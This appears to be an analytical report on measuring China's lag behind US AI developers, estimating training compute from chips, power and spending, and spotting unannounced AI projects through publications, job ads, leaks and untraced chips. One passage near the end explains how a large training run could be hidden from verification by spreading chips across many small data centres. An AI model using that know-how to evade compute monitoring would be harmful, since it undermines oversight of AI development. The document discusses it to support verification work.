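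Percentage gaps from different tests can't be combined to show a trend. Stanford's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March and Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% two months later, but that doesn't show that the lead grew. On Epoch's ECI, percentage gaps are meaningless because the scale is arbitrary. An eight-point gap is about 5% of a score of 158, but if Epoch added 100 points to every model's score, the same gap would be about 3%.

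The gap in points can grow while the lag in time shrinks. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored about 17% higher on Artificial Analysis' index than GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. A Western model comparable to GLM-5.2 had come out four months earlier. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, a 38% lead. But *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

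Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, which explains some of the difference. But a large jump by the leader would have a similar effect, because it would immediately widen the gap in points without changing the date on which the leader passed the follower's score.

### What the main estimates compare

Epoch AI compares the two countries by taking the best Chinese model on each day since 2023 and finding how long ago the best American model was at the same level. It treats scores within one point as equal. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months and averages seven. The 14-month lag was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The average covers the whole period, so it is a poor estimate of the latest lag, and the data end in December 2025.

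The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in spring 2026. It found the model about level with GPT-5, which was eight months older, and concluded that the American lead was growing. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda and points to an independent index on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. V4 Pro's results also varied by subject, and it nearly matched the best American models in mathematics.

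*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models on hacking ability only. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran long simulated attacks on computer networks. In one, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

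AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two types of task and is not a margin of error. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

| Estimate by | Latest data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | December 2025 | Best Chinese and US models on the ECI, average since 2023 | 7 months |
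| CAISI | Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and older US models | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models on the ECI, average since January | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Artificial Analysis | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and older Western models | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Two open-weight models and older closed ones, hacking only | 4–7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | Best Chinese and US benchmark scores | 3% |
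| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and older closed models | 93 days |

Only estimates made in the same way can show whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the later fall in its estimate to four to seven months is good evidence of narrowing, at least in hacking. But in December 2025 AISI also published a figure of four to eight months, based on other organisations' general tests. An analyst who started from that figure would have seen almost no change. In November 2026, Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, reported a lag of six to seven months in hacking, measured with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. This doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because Epoch used a different method from AISI.

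### Kimi K3 and why estimates disagree

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3. Within hours, according to NDTV, it became the first Chinese model to lead a coding leaderboard run by the testing company Arena. It came third on Artificial Analysis' broader index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By September it was ninth because American companies had released better models, The Korea Times reports in *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

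K3's lag at release depended on how it was measured. On the coding leaderboard it was zero. On Artificial Analysis' index, K3 trailed Fable 5, the first released model with a higher score, by 37 days, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The lag is much longer if unreleased models count. *China's Mythos Moment*, in the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, judged that K3 was approaching Mythos but had not matched it. Anthropic had been using Mythos internally since February, so by this measure K3 was about five months behind, or more.

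The fall to ninth place shows another problem with launch-day comparisons, which is that they measure the lag when it is shortest. A country's lag grows by one day every day until it releases a better model. If a developer releases a model every four months and is two months behind on each release day, it will be six months behind just before the next release and four months behind on average.

#### Narrow tests

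Chinese models are probably closest to the frontier in coding. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes the model as narrower than its American rivals. It adds that many developers, not only Chinese ones, buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail. This can close the gap on those benchmarks faster than elsewhere.

Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to the Hindustan Times. The gap on private tests is probably the better guide to how the models perform on unfamiliar work.

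#### Open-weight and closed models

Many figures quoted as China's lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. This usually gives a similar result to comparing Chinese models with American ones, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. But an open-weight comparison leaves out Alibaba's large Qwen 4 model, which is available only through Alibaba's own service, and can include American models such as Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka puts 177 days behind.

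The lag is longer for people who want to run a model on their own hardware. K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the set-up Mozilla lists for it needs at least 64 AI chips. In *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Tom's Hardware reports that the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip 23 points below.

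#### Unreleased models

Most published estimates of the lag compare release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this understates the American lead, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly. It adds a personal estimate of two months to the lead to correct for this. The right correction could shrink if Chinese developers also start holding models back, because outsiders would then underestimate them too. In July, Chinese regulators were reportedly considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

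#### Distillation

*Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale without permission. The Chinese government rejected the accusation and said that many AI companies use the technique. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic has reported one campaign by Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models and targeted software engineering and other long tasks.

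A distilled model's score is a fair measure of what the model can do on that test, but a poorer measure of its developer's own research. A company that has matched a six-month-old American model partly by training on its outputs may need much longer than six months to reach the same level on its own. The skills gained this way may also be concentrated in the tasks for which the company collected outputs, so a coding test can overstate the model's general ability.

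### How long the follower will need to catch up

A lag depends on the leader's past progress, while the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level depends on the follower's future progress. K2.6 was 6.1 ECI points behind on its release day. Chinese models would close that gap in 5.3 months if they improved by 14 points a year, in 7.4 months at 10 points a year, and in 3.7 months at 20.

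Mozilla's report on open-source AI, which uses METR's time horizons, shows how far these figures can diverge. It estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed models, and that time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. The closed models were therefore 0.8 of a doubling ahead, a gain the open-weight models could match in 3.1 months. The closed models would keep improving during that time, so at these rates the two groups would draw level after about 11 months.

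That forecast already looks doubtful. In November Tom's Hardware suggested that the gap could instead grow to nine months, because the American government had restricted chip rentals abroad and American developers had made their models harder to distil. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

The time needed to catch up is especially hard to predict when the leader has just made an unusual jump. AISI warns that its estimate does not show whether open-weight models can repeat the recent jumps in hacking ability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In June 2026, Z.ai's cofounder Jie Tang predicted that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. Late in the year, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* still predicted such a model "within months". If it comes in December, China will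 have taken about ten months from when Anthropic had Mythos internally, much longer than most published lags.

### The gap if the leader slowed down

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. A six-month pause would cut a seven-month lead to one month, but only if Chinese developers kept their present pace without new American models to learn from.

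ChinaTalk thinks they would not, and that anyone deciding whether to slow down needs to know how large the gap would be in that case. It starts from an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and that this should give them a lead of about 13 months, judging by how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past. That is 3.25 months for each doubling of computing power. IFP estimates that distillation makes up 6.5 of the 13 months for China, leaving a lag of 6.5 months, close to the measured one.

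Chinese developers also save money by buying training data months after American companies paid full price for it, and they learn from published and stolen research. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another rider's slipstream. It concludes that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of China's progress depends on following American companies and that this half stops as soon as those companies pause. During a six-month pause, China would then make only three months' worth of progress, and a seven-month American lead would shrink to four months instead of one.

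But that half would probably not stop at once. Chinese developers could keep learning from American models that are already public, and a developer seven months behind still has plenty of them to copy. The argument works better for a policy of delaying releases while research continues. If American companies held each model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have only older models to copy, and the gap between the two countries' internal frontiers might stay the same or grow. Meanwhile, the gap between their released models could shrink, so outsiders who looked only at public scores would think China was catching up.

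The 6.5 months for distillation are also uncertain, because IFP based the figure on limited evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its own R1 model. If 16 times the computing power were worth a lead of only ten months, distillation would need to account for 3.5 months of catching up. Epoch AI points out that developers with little computing power have a strong reason to use it well, so some of the catching up may come from efficiency instead. ChinaTalk replies that richer developers can run more experiments and should find at least as many improvements. Graham Webster, a Stanford specialist on Chinese technology policy, insists that Chinese models are good partly because of "real innovation".

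In *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* (Transpacifica), Webster also questions whether there is a single gap to measure. Some tasks are possible only with American models, while others may be possible only with Chinese ones, such as running a strong model on one's own computers without asking its developer. Measuring the gap as a single number of months leaves out the tasks that may require Chinese models.

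Not every policy depends on what would happen in a slowdown. For example, people who defend computer networks need to know when anyone will be able to download a model with today's best hacking abilities and no safeguards, which depends on how soon the follower will catch up.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, raises a more basic difficulty for those who do want to slow AI development. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead is always better. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts". Someone who holds that view could reject a slowdown no matter how large the measured lead was.

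## Estimating training compute from chips, power and money

Outsiders can often estimate how many chips and how much electricity a developer has before it releases the models trained on them. They can use these estimates to work out roughly how much compute was used to train a model, or how large a training run the developer could do next.

### Counting chips

A chip's *peak speed* is the number of operations it could do each second if it never had to wait. In practice, chips often wait for data from memory or from other chips. The share of the peak that they achieve is their *utilisation*, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts at 30–50% for large training runs. The formula is:

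training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

OpenAI did not publish these figures for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, but some of them leaked. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the leak suggests that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion (3.12 × 10¹⁴) operations a second. With 35% utilisation and 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, the calculation is:

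25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 8.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The estimate falls to 1.8 × 10²⁵ with 30% utilisation and 90 days, and rises to 3.4 × 10²⁵ with 50% and 100 days. These figures differ by less than a factor of two, but both depend on the leak being right. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 in its least certain category, where the true figure could be up to 31 times higher or lower, because the number of chips and the training duration come from secondhand reports.

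The top of that range, about 7 × 10²⁶, is hard to believe. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, calculates that a run of 6 × 10²⁶ would take 100,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips about 100 days. Epoch AI's records show no single data centre with that much computing power until September 2024.

The estimate also depends on the number format used in training. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit ones, so an analyst who guesses the wrong format will be off by a factor of two, even with an exact chip count.

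### Counting parameters and data

A second method needs no information about chips. It uses the number of *parameters*, which are the values that training adjusts, and the number of tokens in the training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

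*Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the network design behind today's language models, gives enough detail to test the formula. Its larger model had 213 million parameters and trained on about 7.5 billion tokens, so the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in lookup tables that turn words into numbers, because reading from a table takes no arithmetic. Without them the formula gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸.

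Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these *active parameters* count toward training compute. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An analyst who used all the parameters would get a figure 20 times too high.

Epoch AI prefers this method when the details are available, because it avoids guessing the utilisation. The details are usually available for open-weight models but not for the leading closed ones.

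#### Clues from price and speed

When a developer keeps a model's size secret, the model's price can give a rough idea of it. A larger model needs more operations for each token, so it costs more to run and, on the same chips, usually generates text more slowly. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input to GPT-4.5 as for input to GPT-4o, and ten times as much for output. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, thinks this probably reflects the model's size. Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier Claude models, which Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, takes as some evidence that it is about five times larger. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* cites GPT-5's lower cost and faster output as signs that it was not a major scale-up.

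Knowing a model's size is not enough to determine its training compute. A model five times larger than its predecessor used five times the compute if it trained on the same amount of data, but 25 times if the data also grew fivefold.

Prices also depend on competition, profit margins and improvements in chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. So it makes sense to compare prices only between models that the same company was selling at about the same time.

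#### Clues from test scores

When a developer hasn't disclosed a model's training compute, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from the model's test scores. It plots the scores of other models against their known training compute, fits a curve, and reads off the compute that corresponds to the model's score. This can fill a gap in a table, but using the estimate as evidence of progress is circular, because an analyst who estimated the model's capability from it would just get the test scores back. Epoch AI advises leaving such estimates out of any study of how compute affects scores.

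### Reading a data centre from outside

Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Rows of backup generators, an electrical substation and a lot of cooling equipment usually distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse when seen from above.

Cooling equipment is especially useful for estimating power because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI counts and measures the cooling units and their fans, then uses manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat they can remove. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, it saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

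Permits can also reveal plans before anyone has built much. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a developer normally needs a permit that lists how many it will install and how powerful they are. Backup generators used to be a good guide to a site's peak power, but at the largest sites they increasingly cover only part of it.

#### From megawatts to chips

A server with eight H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips need 12,500 servers and about 130 megawatts. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which gives 145 megawatts, close to SemiAnalysis' figure of 150 megawatts. Cooling and other losses add 20–40%, so the whole site needs 174 to 203 megawatts.

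A news report of a "200-megawatt data centre" could refer to any of these figures. If it means the whole site, an analyst who divides 200 megawatts by the server power per chip will estimate 157,000 chips when there may be only about 100,000.

The analyst also has to know which chips the data center contains. Epoch AI usually infers this from what the company was buying around that time. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so computing capacity grows faster than power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven. These rates are equivalent to 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth a year, which implies that computing per watt rose by about 40% a year.

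#### How large the errors are

Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its estimates of computing power in megawatts are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its six sources for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

Larger mistakes happen when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook another kind of cooler for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though one can hold tens of thousands of chips. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, also notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read the images, which makes the work harder to repeat.

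The list of sites is also incomplete. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30–79%. Smaller sites are easy to miss, and some countries publish few permits. Epoch AI has still measured one important Chinese site, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. That site has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

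### Dividing the chips among developers

The owner of a data centre may not be the company that uses it. SpaceX's AI division owns the older Colossus 1 site, for example, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each developer has by combining data-centre estimates with financial filings, analysts' figures and developers' disclosures about their power use. It gives the results as the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

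| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its total power over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The estimate for Google DeepMind is much less certain because Google also uses its chips for other products and rents them to customers. Either company could therefore rank above the other.

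The table is also a year old. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so the current figures are probably far higher.

### What spending and revenue add

Analysts can convert spending into compute using the price of renting a chip. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a price of $1.50–$3.00 an hour and a utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. At those rates, $100 million buys between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The low end is slightly less than GPT-4's training compute, and the high end is almost four times as much. The same money buys fewer operations in reinforcement learning, where much of the time goes to generating attempts and utilisation is lower.

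Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending was growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. This is good evidence that Anthropic has been closing the gap shown in the table, though some of the money pays for serving customers rather than training.

Capital spending gives an earlier warning. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks. A company that commits $38 billion to AI data centres should therefore add roughly a gigawatt once they are finished, which can take less than two years for the largest sites. But it may be unclear who will use the capacity. OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks that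 the five developers in the table together used less than half.

Revenue is evidence about both results and resources, since customers pay for models they find useful and their money pays for more chips. Todd calls revenue a favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026.

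Todd explains how this apparent acceleration could happen without any company growing faster. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If one company grows tenfold and the other threefold, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold when the first company starts with 10% of the total and 6.5-fold when it starts with half.

Revenue also comes from models already on sale, so it lags behind research. Growth in sales can slow research in the short run, because chips used to serve new customers are not available for experiments.

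### From compute to capability

More training compute reliably improves a model when nothing else changes. In 2024 Meta released eight Llama 3 models of very different sizes within eight months, too short for training methods to change much. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used these models to work out how test scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and it scored as well as the trend predicted or better.

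GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), even though it came out six months later and was better at many useful tasks, including coding. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Then they learned to train reasoning models, and extra post-training became so effective that they could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training matched $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind of post-training.

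Each GPT generation before GPT-5 used about 100 times as much compute as the last. An analyst who counted OpenAI's chips would have correctly predicted that GPT-5 would break this pattern, because continuing it would have required 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that this would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company needed them for customers and experiments. But the analyst would have been wrong to infer from GPT-5's size that it would be weaker than GPT-4.5. Conversely, xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model but was not clearly better than smaller rivals.

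#### Experiments use most of the research compute

The training run that produces a released model accounts for a small part of a developer's research spending. Denain and Wu estimate that such runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The figures were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that published their spending when they listed their shares. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released.

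A lab can expand its research effort while using less compute for its final training run. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

#### How fast training becomes more efficient

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers call this *algorithmic progress*. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third in a year, the rate of algorithmic progress is threefold per year.

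Analysts have measured algorithmic progress in several ways. *The Price of Progress* starts from the falling cost of running open models and removes the part due to cheaper chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares Llama models of different ages. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, reviews the published estimates and adds his own best guess, which includes post-training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers only how quickly the compute requirement falls for a capability level that has already been reached.

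| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | about 3-fold | – |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 5-fold or 8-fold, depending on the method | 2–10 or 6–10 |
| Epoch AI | about 10-fold | 2–50 (80% interval) |
| MIRI | about 20-fold, for the coming year | 2–200 (80% interval) |

The uncertainty grows quickly because the gains compound. After three years at Ho's best guess, matching GPT-4 would take a thousandth of the original compute, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. It would take an eighth at the low end of Ho's interval and 1/125,000 at the high end.

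The ranges are wide partly because developers rarely publish training compute, so each trend is estimated from only a few models. Ho's earlier work also assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that true growth could be as much as nine times slower than that work found.

The gain may also depend on how much compute a developer uses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern language models with an older type of network. Ho reports that the modern design was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating the trend to 10²³ FLOP implies a gain of more than 20,000-fold, but the largest experiments used only 10¹⁸ FLOP, 100,000 times less compute.

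If the pattern holds, some of the progress that seems to come from many new ideas comes from using a few old ones at larger scale. A developer that could not get more chips would then improve more slowly than the published rates suggest. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the rest, and points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

### What inputs can bound

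An estimate of how many chips a developer has puts an upper limit on the size of its training runs. If OpenAI had used all the chips it had at the end of 2025 on one 100-day run, with 8-bit numbers and 35% utilisation, it could have reached about 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 450 times GPT-4's compute. Using the top of Epoch AI's interval and assuming 50% utilisation gives a safer limit of 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

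The likely figure is much lower. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025. If about 10% of the research half goes to final training runs, those runs use 5% of the total, equivalent to running the whole fleet for 18 days a year. That is about 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, shared among all the models OpenAI finishes that year.

The upper limit holds only if the analyst has counted every chip, and the owners of some chips are unknown. Counting only known data centres gives a minimum. A government that wanted to hide a large run could also spread it over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts, while roughly 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts. Twenty such groups of chips, linked over a network, would form a cluster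 of 100,000 without any one site using a conspicuous amount of power.

Even a complete count would not set a limit on capability, because training keeps getting more efficient. At the rates in Ho's interval, a developer that bought no new chips for a year could still train a model that would have needed 2 to 50 times as much compute the year before.

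## Looking for work that has not been announced

Unannounced work may be results that a known developer hasn't disclosed or a whole project that nobody has declared. The leading developers almost always have unannounced results. Only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024 went on the final training of released models, so outsiders couldn't see most of the work. Evidence of unannounced work at these developers is therefore useful only if it points to a particular subject or scale. An undeclared project is much less likely to exist, and people look for one mainly by tracking chips and buildings.

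### What a known developer may be holding back

#### Missing papers

Industry's share of the papers at the main AI conferences has fallen. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of empirical papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 50,000 papers from ten conferences and found that the share acknowledging industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

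Secrecy could cause such a fall, and Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may have become more reluctant to publish work close to their products. But the share can fall even if companies publish as much as before. The five conferences accepted 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so industry authors would have had to write about ten times as many to keep their share. Gnewuch and Ruas add that companies may be publishing on their own websites instead, which a count of conference papers would not include. Their data end in 2022, before most of the commercial boom in chatbots.

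More recent evidence suggests that companies really are withholding information. The Information reported in June 2026 that frontier AI companies were publishing less research, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) found that the industry as a whole was withholding key information. But if every company publishes less, one company's silence is weak evidence about that company.

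Silence can also mean that a company has nothing to publish. According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, a team led by John Ioannidis of Stanford examined 317 AI companies valued at over $1 billion and found that 166 had never led a research paper. The number of papers did not correlate with a company's valuation. Even at OpenAI, which employs about 4,500 people, only eight people had written five or more papers. Ioannidis had earlier coined the term "stealth research" for Theranos, a blood-testing company that published no evidence for its technology and turned out to be a fraud.

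A gap in publication is stronger evidence of unannounced work when the analyst should have expected more papers. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counted 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, or about six a year, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023, or about 78 a year. If one in six of these items concerned training methods (an invented figure), OpenAI would publish an average of 0.5 items on the subject per half-year and Google DeepMind 6.5. If items appear independently, then even with no change of policy OpenAI would publish nothing on the subject in 61% of half-years, and Google DeepMind in about 0.15%.

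If a company withholding its results publishes nothing, the likelihood ratio for six months of silence is 1.6 for OpenAI and more than 600 for Google DeepMind. The Google DeepMind figure is far too high, because companies publish in bunches and a reorganisation can end a whole line of work. But silence is stronger evidence when papers had been appearing regularly, which is why Flerov could infer so much when physicists stopped publishing on uranium.

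#### Researchers who go quiet

Famous researchers often publish less notable work after joining a company. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) summarises a study by Jurowetzki and colleagues of 143,000 AI researchers and 1.7 million papers from 2000 to 2021. Moves from universities to industry were becoming more common, and the longer researchers spent in industry, the less cited and less novel their published work became. If an analyst sees this pattern in one person's work, they can probably infer only that the person changed jobs.

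Comparing researchers with their colleagues is more informative. If eight specialists in one technique all stop publishing within a few months while the rest of the company carries on, a general policy of secrecy can't explain it. The company may have found something valuable, but it may also have given up on the technique and moved the group to a product. Checking whether the company is still recruiting people with the same skill would help tell these apart.

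#### Job advertisements

A company has to describe a job to fill it, so its advertisements can reveal new kinds of work. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device. One, for a camera engineer, mentioned a battery, and another was for a researcher to run models on the device itself, so the device was probably portable and had a camera. OpenAI also had 21 openings in chip design, while Anthropic had none. Google DeepMind had nine openings in robotics, which pointed to a humanoid robot with dexterous hands.

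These are all physical products that need skills the companies had rarely hired for. A better training method needs more of the same researchers, and an advertisement for a "research engineer" looks the same whether or not the method exists. Research roles were also only 7% of openings at OpenAI and 12% at Anthropic. OpenAI's 21 chip roles were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, about 50 of them in research.

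Research's share of openings can be low or falling even when research isn't shrinking. Sales and related roles grew from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's openings in a year, which would reduce research's share even if the number of research openings stayed the same. A single advertisement is also unreliable evidence, because it may lead to ten hires, none, or only a replacement for somebody who left. A missing advertisement is even weaker evidence. xAI had 27 openings for people to prepare training data and the other three had no roles dedicated to this, but Denain and Hutcheson explain that the others tend to hire outside firms for the work or recruit less visibly.

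Job advertisements are most useful for learning about a company's constraints. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* covers six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and finds that they still rely on Nvidia chips while exploring Chinese alternatives. A company has little reason to misstate in an advertisement which chips it uses, since that would attract engineers with the wrong experience.

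#### Departures, leaks and talk

Senior departures are hard to interpret. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, has founded a startup with other former senior Google employees and raised $1.2 billion, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, which relays a Financial Times report. This could mean that Google's research had stalled, or that Dean had seen results promising enough to build a company on. Being able to raise that much money is also an ordinary reason to leave. A better sign of unannounced work would be several specialists in one narrow field moving to the same employer within a few months, since money alone would attract people from many fields.

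Leaks can be far more specific than job advertisements. The leaked chip count and training time for GPT-4, for example, allowed outsiders to calculate its training compute. But a true leak may describe an experiment that the company later abandoned, and an employee or investor who expects to profit from excitement has a reason to exaggerate. Foreign governments may also know more than the public does. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report's conclusion that AI companies' security was too weak to stop a state from stealing their models. A state would have no reason to announce such a theft, so the absence of public leaks doesn't show that a company's secrets are safe.

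Rival companies share suppliers and investors, and their employees talk to each other. An analyst who hears the same rumour from three companies therefore needs to check whether the reports have separate sources. Three independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 27, but if all three go back to one engineer's remark, the ratio is still 3.

### Counting the chips nobody can place

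A large undeclared project would need many specialised chips, so the number of chips without a known owner helps set an upper limit on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) calculate this limit in *How to Catch a GPU* using Epoch AI's figures.

| Frontier AI chips | Number |
|---|---|
| Produced worldwide | 20.2 million |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million |
| Remaining | 4.5 million |
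| – attributed to China | 1.12 million |
| – smaller known companies and unknown owners | 3.36 million |
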